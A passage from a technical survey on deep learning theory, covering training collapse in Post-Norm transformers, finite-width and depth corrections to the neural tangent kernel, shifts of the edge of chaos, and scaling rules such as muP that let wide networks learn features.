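Cowsik and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric dynamics of signal propagation predict trainability of transformers*, calculated how fast the angles between tokens and the sizes of gradients change with depth. They found that these two rates at initialisation were good predictors of the test loss after training. Their approximation averages the numerator and denominator of the attention weights separately. Giorlandino and Goldt point out that it therefore misses entropy collapse.

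Giorlandino and Goldt tested their predictions on 60-layer versions of BERT, a Post-Norm language model that fills in missing words. They mapped the settings of $\alpha$ and the query and key weights that should lead to rank collapse, entropy collapse or successful training. They trained two models from each region on short children's stories, and the models in both collapse regions failed to train, as predicted. Because the test used only two models per region, it supports the division into regions but gives little evidence about the exact boundaries.

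Their theory fits less well when each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, as in models that generate text. Early tokens then have few others to average over, so collapse appears mainly late in the sequence. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, studied this case by replacing random attention with an equal average over all tokens so far. In their formula for long sequences, each Post-Norm layer also multiplies a ratio of the form $c/(1-c)$ by a constant, where $c$ is now the share of the representations that all tokens have in common. At their standard initialisation the constant is $10/9$, or a factor of nearly 160 over 48 layers. When they subtracted the equal average from the attention weights, most of the growth in similarity disappeared.

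Wang and colleagues then trained 48-layer models with about 180 million parameters on web text. The Post-Norm model trained stably for 40,000 steps at a maximum learning rate of 0.0006, but collapsed after about 2,640 steps at 0.0008. Similarity at initialisation can therefore indicate a risk of collapse, but it does not determine the outcome. They could not explain what triggers the collapse at a particular step.

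Vanishing gradients explain why the model fails to recover. Once tokens are alike, updates make the vectors before normalisation longer. Normalisation divides these vectors by their length, and on the backward pass it divides the gradient by the same length. In a Post-Norm network the whole gradient, including the part on the skip path, passes through this division at every layer, whereas in a Pre-Norm network the skip path avoids it. Within ten steps of the collapse, gradients in the early layers of the Post-Norm model fell by orders of magnitude, while those in the later layers changed much less. The model could not recover because the early layers, which would have to make the tokens different again, received almost no signal.

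A fully collapsed model gives the same prediction at every position, so its loss is lowest when it assigns each token a probability equal to that token's overall frequency in the text. The loss of the collapsed runs stayed close to this minimum.

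## Networks whose depth is comparable to their width

The infinite-width kernels of the earlier sections leave out a small random error in every layer. These errors hardly matter in a network much wider than it is deep, but they compound when the depth $L$ is a sizeable fraction of the width $n$. Two networks drawn from the same distribution can then have very different kernels.

### How small errors compound

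Take a ReLU network at the edge of chaos, with $\sigma_w^2=2$ and no biases, and follow one input through it. Let $Q^l$ be the variance of the pre-activations in layer $l$, given the weights of all earlier layers. Those pre-activations are then independent Gaussians, $z_j^l=\sqrt{Q^l}\,g_j$, and

$$Q^{l+1}=Q^l\cdot\frac2n\sum_{j=1}^n\phi(g_j)^2.$$

The factor that multiplies $Q^l$ has mean 1. Each term $2\phi(g_j)^2$ has mean square 6 and therefore variance 5, so the factor has variance $5/n$. Infinite-width theory sets the factor to 1, but in a layer of 100 neurons it typically differs from 1 by about 22%.

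The factors in different layers are independent, so their mean squares multiply:

$$\frac{\mathbb E[(Q^L)^2]}{\mathbb E[Q^L]^2}=\Big(1+\frac5n\Big)^{L-1}\approx e^{5L/n}.$$

This ratio tends to 1 as the width grows at fixed depth, and it grows without limit as the depth grows at fixed width. If both grow while $\tau=L/n$ stays fixed, it tends to $e^{5\tau}$, so the size of the signal remains random even in the limit. Taking the width to infinity first removes this randomness.

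Li, Nica and Roy (2022), in *The Neural Covariance SDE*, described the joint limit as a continuous random process. The logarithm of $Q$ changes by a small independent random amount in each layer, so after $\tau n$ layers it is Gaussian, with mean $-5\tau/2$ and variance $5\tau$ if $Q$ starts at 1. The average of $Q$ over random networks stays at 1 because a few networks have very large signals, but the median falls to $e^{-5\tau/2}$. For $L=n$, the median is 8% of the mean, and only about 13% of networks lie above the mean.

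If the layers have different widths, the sum of $1/n_l$ over the layers replaces $L/n$, so a single layer of 10 neurons adds as much randomness as ten layers of 100 neurons each.

### The variance of the kernel and its first change

The NTK contains the same products of random factors. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied ReLU networks at the edge of chaos whose biases start at zero but take part in training. The mean of the empirical NTK for a single input does not depend on the width at all:

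$$\mathbb E\big[\hat\Theta_0(x,x)\big]=L\Big(\frac{\|x\|^2}{n_0}+\frac12\Big).$$

The ratio of the kernel value's mean square to its squared mean is $e^{5L/n}$, up to constant factors. The ratio would be 1 if every random network had the same value, and it is 2 when the standard deviation equals the mean.

The proof expresses the output as a sum over paths. A path starts at one input coordinate, passes through one neuron in each hidden layer and ends at the output. If every neuron on the path is active, it contributes the input coordinate times the product of the weights on the path. Differentiating with respect to one weight keeps only the paths through that weight. The kernel is therefore a sum over pairs of paths that share a marked weight, and its square is a sum over sets of four paths with two marked weights.

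The weights are symmetric around zero, so a term survives averaging only if its paths use every weight an even number of times. Two paths must then coincide, which gives the exact mean. Four paths must form two pairs. While the pairs run through different neurons, they contribute what they would to the squared mean. When all four paths meet at one neuron, there are three ways to pair them afterwards instead of one, and only one neuron has to be active instead of two, which is twice as likely. A meeting therefore multiplies the contribution by 6. Two random paths meet in a given layer with probability $1/n$, so the average factor per layer is

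$$\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\cdot1+\frac1n\cdot6=1+\frac5n.$$

Hanin and Nica used the same method to find how much the kernel changes in the first training step on $x$, under the squared loss. For inputs of length 1 and learning rate $\eta$, the average relative change is of order

$$\eta\,\frac{L^2}{n\,n_0}\,e^{5L/n}.$$

The input dimension $n_0$ appears because such inputs are much shorter than those in most of the theory. For inputs of squared length $n_0$, the general formula gives a relative change in the kernel of order $\eta\,(L^2/n)\,e^{5L/n}$ after one step. The largest stable learning rate at the edge of chaos scales as $1/L$, so a stable first step changes the kernel by a relative amount of order $(L/n)\,e^{5L/n}$. This change vanishes like $1/n$ at fixed depth, in agreement with the 2018 theorem, but does not vanish if depth grows in proportion to width.

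Hanin and Nica inferred that very large networks may learn features if they are also deep. They expected the useful values of $L/n$ to be small but nonzero, because fully connected ReLU networks become numerically unstable to train when the ratio is large. Their theorems do not establish feature learning, because they concern one input at a time and so do not rule out that all entries of the kernel grow by a common factor, which would change only the speed of training.

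### The kernel in all three phases

Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, replaced the unknown constants with exact limits and covered ReLU networks in all three phases, again with biases that start at zero. In the chaotic phase, where $\sigma_w^2>2$,

$$\frac{\mathbb E[\hat\Theta_0(x,x)^2]}{\mathbb E[\hat\Theta_0(x,x)]^2}\;\to\;\frac{e^{5\tau}}{2\tau}\Big(1-\frac{1-e^{-4\tau}}{4\tau}\Big).$$

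For $\tau=0.5$, the first fraction is $e^{2.5}\approx12.2$ and the bracket is $1-0.865/2\approx0.57$, so the ratio is 6.9.

The formula comes from splitting the NTK into one term per layer. The term for layer $l$ is the squared length of the signal from below times the squared length of the gradient from above, so it contains one random factor for each layer. Squaring a single term gives an average factor of $1+5/n$ per layer, as before. Two terms from different layers differ only in the layers between them, where one has the forward factor and the other has the backward factor. These two factors share only the number of active neurons, and their product averages $1+1/n$. The product of the two terms therefore averages about $e^{5\tau-4s}$, where $s$ is the distance between their layers divided by $n$. Averaging this over all pairs of layers gives the formula.

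| $L/n$ | $e^{5L/n}$ | Chaotic phase | Edge of chaos, $n_0=n$ | Ordered phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 148 | 56 | 23 | 1 |

The values at the edge are lower because the bias gradients, which contain only the backward factors, make up a sizeable part of the kernel there. For $L$ far above $n$, both formulas are smaller than $e^{5\tau}$ by a factor that grows with $\tau$, so the constants in Hanin and Nica's bounds can be valid only over a limited range of $L/n$. Seleznova and Kutyniok checked the limits by drawing 500 random networks for each setting, at widths of 100, 200 and 500. The measured ratios followed the curves closely.

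The formulas also give a practical estimate of how wide a network must be for the infinite-width theory to apply. At the edge with $n_0=n$, the ratio is about $1+2.25\,L/n$ when $L/n$ is small. Keeping the standard deviation below 10% of the mean therefore requires a width of about 225 times the depth, or 1,350 neurons for six layers. The bound of Arora and colleagues required more than 100 million neurons for a similar accuracy, although it also guarantees that accuracy with high probability.

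The networks in earlier experiments fall on both sides of this line. Lee and colleagues compared the linear model with a ReLU network that had five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons, so $L/n$ was about 0.003. Hayou and colleagues trained critical ReLU networks with 200 layers of 300 neurons, so $L/n$ was 0.67. At that ratio, the kernel's standard deviation is about twice its mean.

These results apply to the diagonal of the kernel matrix. For two different inputs, Seleznova and Kutyniok proved only that the average entry is between 0.25 and 1 times the diagonal value, and that its ratio of mean square to squared mean is at most 16 times that of the diagonal. In simulations, this ratio was only slightly larger than on the diagonal.

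### A predictable kernel with little information

In the ordered phase the ratio tends to 1 at any $L/n$, so the kernel becomes deterministic even when depth and width grow together. For example, if $\sigma_w^2=1$ and the biases are initialized to zero, the signal's variance halves in every layer and the weight gradients fade with it, so only the bias gradients remain. The output bias contributes 1 to the kernel, the biases one layer below contribute about $\tfrac12$, those below them $\tfrac14$, and so on, for a total of 2. Most of this total comes from the last few layers, so only a few random factors affect the kernel significantly, and each has a variance of order $1/n$.

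But half of this kernel comes from the output bias, whose gradient is 1 for every input, and most of the rest comes from layers in which all inputs already look alike. The kernel is predictable because it hardly depends on the input. For very deep networks, the infinite-width theory is therefore most accurate where it predicts extremely slow training.

The transition is gradual in real networks. In the ordered phase, about $1/(1-\sigma_w^2/2)$ layers contribute to the kernel, and the kernel becomes random again when this number is comparable to the width $n$.

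### Does the kernel stay fixed during training?

In earlier experiments, Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020), in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, trained tanh and ReLU networks of width 256 on 128 MNIST images at many depths and weight variances. They measured the change in the kernel matrix relative to its initial size. The change was small at every depth in the ordered phase, large and increasing with depth in the chaotic phase, and in between near the edge separating the two phases.

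The kernels of the ordered networks changed little during training, but by 20 layers most of these networks no longer reached a low training error within 100,000 steps. All networks used the same learning rate, $10^{-5}$, so a small change in the kernel might mean only that the network had learned little.

Seleznova and Kutyniok's later theorem about the first training step has a similar limitation. At a constant learning rate, the relative change in the kernel tends to zero in the ordered phase and to infinity in the chaotic phase. But the largest stable learning rate in the chaotic phase shrinks exponentially with depth, so part of that growth comes from taking too large a step. In their longer experiment, however, which trained networks with 20 layers of 300 neurons on MNIST, the kernel changed noticeably even in the ordered phase. Its entries for pairs of digits from the same class grew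 relative to those for pairs from different classes, most quickly early in training.

Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, came closer to a fair comparison by training every network toward a mean squared error of 0.1. They set each network's learning rate to the inverse of its kernel's largest eigenvalue and measured how much the kernel's shape changed, ignoring its size. In fully connected tanh networks, this change generally grew with $L/n$ in all three phases. A kernel that is nearly the same in every random network can therefore still change during training, and the ordered phase does not guarantee lazy training. The deepest ordered networks did not train at all. Matveev and colleagues suggested that deep networks in this phase may need more steps to reach the target error, which would give their kernels more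 time to change.

### Treating depth over width as a small correction

When $L/n$ is small but not zero, one can compute the departure from infinite width as a correction. Dan Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin developed this approach in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021). They expanded averages over random networks in powers of $1/n$, with the infinite-width theory as the leading term. At the edge of chaos, each layer passes on the corrections from earlier layers and adds its own, so the effective expansion parameter is the ratio of depth to width. After $L$ layers, the first-order term is proportional to $L/n$ and the second-order term to $(L/n)^2$.

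For the ReLU signal, this means replacing $e^{5\tau}$ with $1+5\tau$. The first-order value is close to the exact one at $\tau=0.1$ (1.5 compared with 1.65) but far too small at $\tau=1$ (6 compared with 148).

The first-order theory has three groups of quantities:

- For the outputs of a random network, it gives a correction to the average covariance and a measure of how far the outputs are from Gaussian.
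- For the kernel, it gives a correction to the mean, the covariances between different entries, and the covariances between the kernel and the outputs. The last of these matter because a network with an unusually large output also tends to have an unusually large kernel.
- For training, it needs two further objects, the dNTK and the ddNTK. They contain higher derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters, and determine how the kernel moves and how that motion itself changes.

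The third group lets the kernel depend on the training data, which it cannot do at infinite width, where $L/n=0$. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin argued from this that there is a best ratio of depth to width. As the ratio grows, the kernel adapts more, but random networks also differ more from one another, and at some point these differences outweigh the benefit. They estimated the best ratio with an information-theoretic calculation for random networks and found that it depends on the activation function. The calculation supports a small nonzero ratio, as Hanin and Nica had also expected, but it does not measure which trained networks predict best.

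This theory has been hard to use mainly because every quantity follows a recursion from layer to layer, and deriving the recursions by hand is very laborious. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2026) simplifies the task with a method from particle physics, where the leading description is also Gaussian and interactions add small corrections. The outer points of a diagram represent the quantities in the average, such as two pre-activations and a kernel entry. Fixed rules determine which lines and junctions may connect them, what power of $1/n$ each junction carries, and which formula it represents. To find a correction, one draws all the diagrams of the required order, translates each into a formula, and adds the formulas.

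Guillen and colleagues implemented the complete first-order recursions for several inputs and compared the resulting kernels with averages over $10^5$ to $10^6$ random networks with GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. At the fourth layer, the corrected kernels matched the averages at widths of about 20 and above, while the infinite-width values were visibly off at width 20. Since $L/n$ is only about 0.2 at that depth and width, the result does not imply that a width of 20 is enough for deep networks.

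They also proved that for ReLU the average of $\hat\Theta_0(x,x)$ has no correction at any order in $1/n$, which agrees with the exact mean that Hanin and Nica found earlier. Entries for two different inputs do have corrections, and the result does not apply to the variance. Comparing only the average diagonal entries with the infinite-width theory would therefore make a ReLU network seem much closer to the limit than it is.

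### Correlations as a random process

To predict which inputs a network can tell apart, one needs the joint behaviour of two inputs. In an ordinary ReLU network at the edge, correlations approach 1 within a number of layers that does not grow with the width. If $L$ is proportional to $n$, all inputs have become alike after a vanishing fraction of the depth. Li and colleagues therefore made the activation function more linear as the width grows, following the reshaped activations of Martens and colleagues. They gave it a slope of $1+a_+/\sqrt n$ for positive inputs and $1+a_-/\sqrt n$ for negative ones, where $a_+$ and $a_-$ are constants. In the joint limit, the correlation $c$ between two inputs then follows the stochastic differential equation

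$$dc=\Big[\frac{(a_+-a_-)^2}{2\pi}\big(\sqrt{1-c^2}-c\arccos c\big)-\frac{c\,(1-c^2)}2\Big]d\tau+(1-c^2)\,dB,$$

where $dB$ is a Gaussian random step with variance $d\tau$, and a step of $d\tau$ corresponds to $n\,d\tau$ layers.

The first term in the brackets comes from the infinite-width correlation map of a leaky ReLU. The other two come from finite width and do not depend on the activation function, so even a linear network has them. For $a_+-a_-=1$ and a correlation of 0.3, over the next $n/10$ layers the infinite-width term raises $c$ by about 0.009, the second term lowers it by about 0.014, and the random term has a standard deviation of about 0.29, far larger than either of those changes.

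The random term vanishes at $c=1$, so once the correlation between two inputs comes close to 1, it tends to stay there. Li and colleagues gave the same explanation for why correlations in ordinary ReLU networks approach 1 faster than infinite-width theory predicts. In simulations with 150 layers of 150 neurons, the equation reproduced the full distribution of correlations at the last layer. The infinite-width prediction was a single value, so it missed the distribution's spread and skew.

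The slopes must approach 1 at the rate $1/\sqrt n$. If they approach more slowly, all correlations immediately jump to 1, and if they approach faster, the network behaves like a linear one. For smooth activation functions, the corresponding reshaping replaces $\phi(z)$ by $s\,\phi(z/s)$ with $s$ proportional to $\sqrt n$. The size of the signal can then explode at a finite depth. When $\phi$ has value 0 and slope 1 at the origin, this happens with positive probability if and only if $\tfrac34\phi''(0)^2+\phi'''(0)>0$. For tanh the left-hand side is $-2$, so the probability of such an explosion is zero.

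In this limit, no fixed kernel describes the random network. Its outputs are Gaussian only given their covariance matrix, which is itself random. Conditioning this prior on data has no formula comparable to the single matrix inversion used in the infinite-width case.

### Where the edge of chaos lies at finite width

A practitioner trains one network, so the behaviour of a typical network matters more than an average over many. Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle (2026), in *Optimal Initialization in Depth*, fixed the width and let the depth go to infinity, the reverse of the usual order. For leaky ReLU networks without biases, they proved that the length of the signal in layer $l$ grows or shrinks like $e^{\lambda l}$ in almost every random network, with the same rate $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, for every draw.

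The initialisation of Kaiming He and colleagues keeps the mean squared length constant, but the exponent $\lambda$ is negative at every finite width. With a slope of 0.1 for negative inputs, $\lambda$ is $-0.188$ at width 8, $-0.020$ at width 64 and $-0.001$ at width 1,024. Over 100 layers, the typical length shrinks by a factor of about 150 million at width 8 but only 2.7 at width 128. When the width $n$ is large and the slope for negative inputs is small, $\lambda$ is close to $-5/(4n)$. This agrees with the joint limit, in which the logarithm of the squared length falls by $5/(2n)$ per layer.

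The theorem fails for ordinary ReLU. With probability $2^{-n}$ a random layer switches off every neuron, and at unlimited depth this eventually happens.

Kogler and colleagues proposed increasing the weight variance until the exponent is zero. This removes the systematic shrinkage, but the logarithm of the length still varies between networks by an amount of order $\sqrt L$. They therefore also drew several random networks and kept the one whose output length was closest to 1. They tested these methods on MNIST with 100 layers of 10 neurons, an extreme depth-to-width ratio of 10. Over 100 random seeds, all their variants clearly outperformed the standard initialisations. Some runs did not train at all, and most of the others exceeded 85% accuracy, so a better initialisation mainly raised the chance that training started.

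Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, extended the argument to the distance between two nearby inputs, which defines the edge of chaos. The logarithm of the squared distance takes a random step in each layer, with an average of

$$\log\chi_1+\frac{a_1}n.$$

The constant $a_1$ is negative. Its main part is

$$-\frac12\left(\frac{3\,\mathbb E[\phi'(h)^4]}{\mathbb E[\phi'(h)^2]^2}-1\right),$$

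where $h$ is again a Gaussian pre-activation with variance $q^*$. It arises because the logarithm of a fluctuating average is lower, on average, than the logarithm of its mean. For ReLU this expression is $-5/2$, the same rate as for the signal.

A typical network on the infinite-width edge is therefore slightly ordered, and preserving typical distances requires $\chi_1$ to be a little above 1. For tanh with $\sigma_b^2=0.05$, this means raising $\sigma_w^2$ by about $8/n$ at width $n$. At width 64 the formula gives a shift of 0.12, and simulations gave 0.14. Gradients follow the same random process backwards through the layers. At width 64, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output is 8% of its value at the output on the infinite-width edge, compared with 83% on the corrected edge. With orthogonal weights, which remove part of the randomness, the measured shift is about four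 times smaller.

A few networks in which the squared distance grows dominate its mean, however, so preserving the mean requires a weight variance slightly below the infinite-width edge. Caesar used this to explain why simulations of single networks had found a shift while expansions of averages in $1/n$ had found none. In such an expansion, an exponential change $e^{\gamma L/n}$, for some constant $\gamma$, appears as $1+\gamma L/n+\dots$, which looks like an ordinary correction to the size of the kernel. The exponential change becomes visible as a shifted edge only when the depth is comparable to the width. This also explains why the shift is consistent with Guillen and colleagues' finding that the infinite-width critical initialisation prevents exponential growth with depth at every order in $1/n$.

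Caesar also measured how much of the original similarity between inputs survives in tanh networks, by sending 128 pairs through the same network and comparing their correlations before and after. As long as the network was not too non-linear, the information per pair depended on depth and width only through their ratio and was close to

$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\Big(1+1.2\,\frac nL\Big)\text{ bits}.$$

This is about 1.9 bits at $L/n=0.1$ and 0.6 bits at $L/n=1$. Beyond a certain degree of non-linearity, the systematic drift of correlations towards 1 destroys further information. For smooth activations, where $1-c^l\approx\beta/l$, this threshold corresponds to $\beta\approx L/2$, which is half the value Hayou and colleagues suggested in 2019.

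Caesar combined both results in an initialisation rule, Crinit, and tested it on MNIST with networks of width 64, training 100 networks in each setting for two epochs. The comparison includes the same rule without the finite-width correction:

| Tanh networks with Gaussian weights, width 64 (2026) | 32 layers | 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule, $\sigma_w^2=1$ | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| Same rule as Crinit, infinite-width edge | 95.1% | 89.3% |
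| Crinit, finite-width edge | 95.2% | 90.3% |

At 96 layers, Crinit does much better than the standard rule, mostly because it chooses a better point along the edge and scales the first layer correctly. The correction for finite width adds only 0.9 points, with an uncertainty of 1.2, and at 32 layers it shortened training slightly, from 164 to 159 steps. The shift of the edge is clear in how signals and gradients propagate, but these experiments do not establish that it affects final accuracy.

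### Convolutional, residual and recurrent networks

In a convolutional network, the number of channels $C$ takes the place of the width, which suggests $L/C$ as the variable. No theorem covers this case yet, so Matveev and colleagues measured the NTK of tanh networks with 2 to 32 convolutional layers and 16 to 256 channels, on CIFAR-10 images reduced to $16\times16$ pixels. For each setting and image, they estimated the variance of the kernel from 1,000 random initialisations.

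At the edge of chaos, the variance grew with $L/C$, and the curves for different numbers of channels nearly coincided once the networks were deep and wide enough. In the chaotic phase the variance also grew, but the curves stayed apart, so $L/C$ alone does not determine the variance there. In fully connected networks with the same number of inputs per neuron, the curves coincided both at the edge of chaos and in the chaotic phase. In the ordered phase the variance was small for both architectures.

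The pattern was different when Matveev and colleagues trained the networks to tell airplanes from frogs in 2,048 images. The kernel's shape generally changed more at higher $L/C$, including in the ordered phase, but the curves for different numbers of channels now separated at the edge and were closer together in the chaotic phase. At the same initial variance, the kernel of a convolutional network also changed considerably more than that of a fully connected one, so the variance between random networks is a poor guide to how lazily a convolutional network trains. The experiments covered only one task and one family of networks, with three seeds per setting. They make $L/C$ a plausible variable for the initial kernel at the edge but give little support for using it elsewhere.

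In residual networks with suitably scaled blocks, the kernel approaches the same limit whether width or depth goes to infinity first, so $L/n$ is not the right variable. Recurrent networks are more sensitive to depth than plain ones. According to Matveev and colleagues, linear recurrent networks already show persistent deviations from the infinite-width limit when the depth, here the number of time steps, grows like $\sqrt n$. A likely reason is that these networks reuse one weight matrix at every step. In a plain network, independent errors of size $1/\sqrt n$ partly cancel, so $L$ of them add up to about $\sqrt{L/n}$. If the same error recurs at every step, the total is about $L/\sqrt n$. At a width of 10,000, this total becomes large after about 100 steps, compared with about 10,000 layers in a plain network.

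## Scaling rules that let very wide and deep networks learn features, 2021–2026

The kernel of a wide network can change during training if the network is very deep, but great depth is not necessary. In the 2018 theorem, the kernel stays fixed because of how the NTK parameterisation scales the output and the learning rate with width. Under other scalings, the hidden layers of infinitely wide networks learn features, and since 2023 theorists have looked for similar scaling rules for depth.

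### The output multiplier and the learning rate

Take the earlier network with one hidden layer and a single number as input, with a general multiplier $m$ in place of $1/\sqrt n$,

$$f(x)=m\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,\phi(w_ix),$$

where all the $a_i$ and $w_i$ start as standard Gaussians. Let the multiplier $m$ and the learning rate $\eta$ depend on the width $n$.

The gradient with respect to $w_i$ contains one factor of $m$, so a training step moves $w_i$ by order $\eta m$. This changes the neuron's contribution to the output by order $\eta m^2$. Summed over the $n$ neurons, the output changes by order $n\eta m^2$. To keep this change finite and nonzero at every width, $\eta$ must be proportional to $1/(nm^2)$. Each $w_i$ then moves by order $1/(nm)$.

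| Multiplier $m$ | Learning rate | Output at the start | Movement of each $w_i$ | The same for $n=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt n$ | 1 | Order 1 | $1/\sqrt n$ | 0.01 |
| $n^{-3/4}$ | $\sqrt n$ | $n^{-1/4}$ | $n^{-1/4}$ | 0.1 |
| $1/n$ | $n$ | $1/\sqrt n$ | Order 1 | 1 |

The network's output changes at the same rate during training in all three rows. The top row is the NTK parameterisation, in which the hidden weights hardly move. In the bottom row, the mean-field parameterisation, they move by an amount comparable to their own size at any width. If $m$ shrinks faster than $1/n$, the movement grows with the width and training becomes unstable.

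With $m=1/n$ the output is an average over neurons, so by the law of large numbers it starts at zero. This removes the random starting function of the NNGP theory and the Bayesian interpretation of wide networks that depends on it.

### Which scalings learn features

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended this calculation to deep networks. They considered every rule that sets each layer's multiplier and initial variance, and the overall learning rate, to powers of $n$. They excluded rules under which activations or outputs blow up or the function never changes. For the remaining rules, with tanh or a smooth approximation of ReLU, they proved that in the infinite-width limit either the features in the last hidden layer change by a finite amount or the function follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both.

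The dichotomy also excludes intermediate limits, such as one that follows the kernel equation with a few higher-order terms added. Linear networks are an exception, since training only the first layer of a linear network with one hidden layer changes its features but leaves its kernel fixed.

Among the rules that let networks learn features, Yang and Hu recommended the maximal update parameterisation, or μP, in which every layer changes as much as it can without instability. The table expresses the rules as variances of the weights themselves and the learning rates that act on them, omitting constants and the dependence on the input dimension.

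| Variance at the start; learning rate | Standard | NTK | μP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer weights | $1$; $\eta/n$ | $1$; $\eta$ | $1$; $\eta n$ |
| Weights between hidden layers | $1/n$; $\eta/n$ | $1/n$; $\eta/n$ | $1/n$; $\eta$ |
| Output weights | $1/n$; $\eta/n$ | $1/n$; $\eta/n$ | $1/n^2$; $\eta/n$ |
| Movement of the last hidden features | $1/\sqrt n$ | $1/\sqrt n$ | Order 1 |
| Infinite-width limit | Fixed kernel | Fixed kernel | Feature learning |

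The fourth row follows from the first three. A training step on one layer changes its features by about the size of an output weight times the layer's learning rate times the number of inputs to each neuron. For weights between hidden layers, this is $\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac1n\cdot n=1/\sqrt n$ in the NTK column and $\frac1n\cdot1\cdot n=1$ in the μP column. μP starts with smaller output weights, which shrink the gradients by a factor of $\sqrt n$, and compensates with learning rates $n$ times higher in the layers below.

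Individual weights between hidden layers move very little under μP. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, each weight starts at about 0.01 and changes by about 0.0001 per step. The initial weights have random signs, so their effects on a neuron mostly cancel, but the changes align with the incoming features, so their effects add up. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) expresses this through the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. For weights between hidden layers of equal width, both the initial matrix and its updates should have a spectral norm of order 1. The paper proves that μP is the only stable rule of this kind that meets its condition throughout training. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification of limits to adaptive optimisers.

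Yang and Hu pointed out that a fixed-kernel limit makes pretraining useless. If the features never change, a new output layer trained on them does no better than one trained on random features. They also proved that pretraining gives no benefit even when the whole network is fine-tuned. The fine-tuning experiments with RoBERTa do not contradict this, because those experiments used the kernel at pretrained weights.

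Yang and Hu tested the difference by computing the infinite-width limits for two tasks that depend on learned features. The first was Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word from text, and the second was recognising characters from a few examples of each. In Word2Vec, the NTK's vectors for American cities and states were essentially random, while the μP limit separated the cities from the states. On word analogies and character recognition, the μP limit beat both the NTK and finite networks, and the finite networks approached its performance as they widened. Vyas and colleagues found that performance fell when they widened a network towards its NTK.

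Yang and Hu also trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10. As the width $n$ grew, the highest usable learning rate fell like $1/n$ in the standard parameterisation but stayed constant under μP. This stability is the basis of hyperparameter transfer, in which engineers tune the learning rate and other settings on a narrow model and reuse them on a wide one.

### A kernel that moves

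The 2018 equation for the outputs also holds in a feature-learning limit. Its kernel $\Theta_t$ is again the same for every random draw, but it now changes with time. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, showed how to calculate it. Without biases, the kernel is a sum over layers,

$$\Theta_t(x,x')=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Phi_t^{l-1}(x,x')\,G_t^{l}(x,x').$$

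$\Phi^{l}$ is the average over neurons of the product of their activations on $x$ and $x'$, with $\Phi^0=x\cdot x'/n_0$. $G^l$ is the same average for the backpropagated gradients, with $G^L=1$. At initialisation, $\Phi$ and $G$ are the factors in each term of the NTK's sum over layers, apart from constants, but both change during training.

To follow them, Bordelon and Pehlevan used dynamical mean-field theory, a method from the physics of large disordered systems. In a very wide layer, each neuron behaves like an independent draw from one distribution of possible histories. The pre-activation of a typical neuron in one layer is

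$$z(x,t)=u(x,t)+\gamma_0\int_0^t\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[A(x,t;x_i,s)+\big(y_i-f_s(x_i)\big)\,\Phi(x,t;x_i,s)\Big]\,g(x_i,s)\,ds.$$

The Gaussian part $u$ comes from the initial weights, and the integral adds the effect of training so far. Inside the integral, $g$ is the gradient signal that reached the neuron at the earlier time $s$. $\Phi$ compares the activations of the layer below at the two times, and $A$ accounts for the backward pass using the same weights as the forward pass. The gradients satisfy an analogous equation.

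The histories depend on the kernels, which are themselves averages over the histories, so the algorithm must find both together. It starts with a guess for the kernels, samples many neuron histories from them, averages over these histories to get new kernels, and repeats the sampling and averaging until the kernels stop changing.

The number $\gamma_0$ sets the strength of feature learning. As $\gamma_0\to0$, the integral vanishes and the dynamics reduce to those of the fixed NTK. Setting $\gamma_0=1$ gives the limit Yang and Hu derived.

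A linear network with one hidden layer has a simple solution when the training inputs are orthogonal and equally long. Let $\Delta$ be the length of the error vector and $\|y\|$ the length of the label vector, where $\Delta$ starts. Then

$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt}=-2\,\Delta\,\sqrt{1+\gamma_0^2\,(\|y\|-\Delta)^2}.$$

With $\gamma_0=0$, the error decays like $e^{-2t}$, as the fixed kernel predicts, and falls to 1% of its initial size in 2.3 units of time. With $\gamma_0=1$ and $\|y\|=3$, this takes only 0.97 units, because the square root grows as the network learns. By the end of training, the hidden layer's kernel has grown by a factor of $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ along the direction of the labels and not at all in any other direction, so the similarity it measures between inputs has adapted to the task.

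For small $\gamma_0$, the relative change in the NTK is proportional to $\gamma_0^2L$. A network of width $n$ in the NTK parameterisation has $\gamma_0=1/\sqrt n$, so the relative change is proportional to $L/n$.

For a tanh network with three hidden layers trained on ten CIFAR-10 images, the theory matched the loss, the distribution of pre-activations and the kernels, with nearly perfect agreement from a width of about 500. Bordelon and Pehlevan also tested approximations that need less computation, using a linear network with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. At $\gamma_0=1$, the fixed NTK, the first correction to it and a version of the theory that omits $A$ all differed clearly from the trained network, while the full theory matched it. In convolutional networks trained to separate two CIFAR-10 classes, 250 and 500 channels gave nearly the same learning curves at equal $\gamma_0$.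 This larger task tested only whether the curves were independent of width, because solving the full theory for it would have taken too much computation.

The theory also gives an exact version of the observation that a network's final kernel can reproduce its accuracy. If a ReLU network without biases trains to convergence with weight decay of strength $\lambda$, its predictions match those of kernel regression with its own final NTK, with $\lambda L$ added to the diagonal of the kernel matrix. In the fixed-kernel limit, weight decay eventually shrinks both the kernel and the predictions to zero, but sufficiently strong feature learning prevents this.

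### Why residual branches shrink like $1/\sqrt L$

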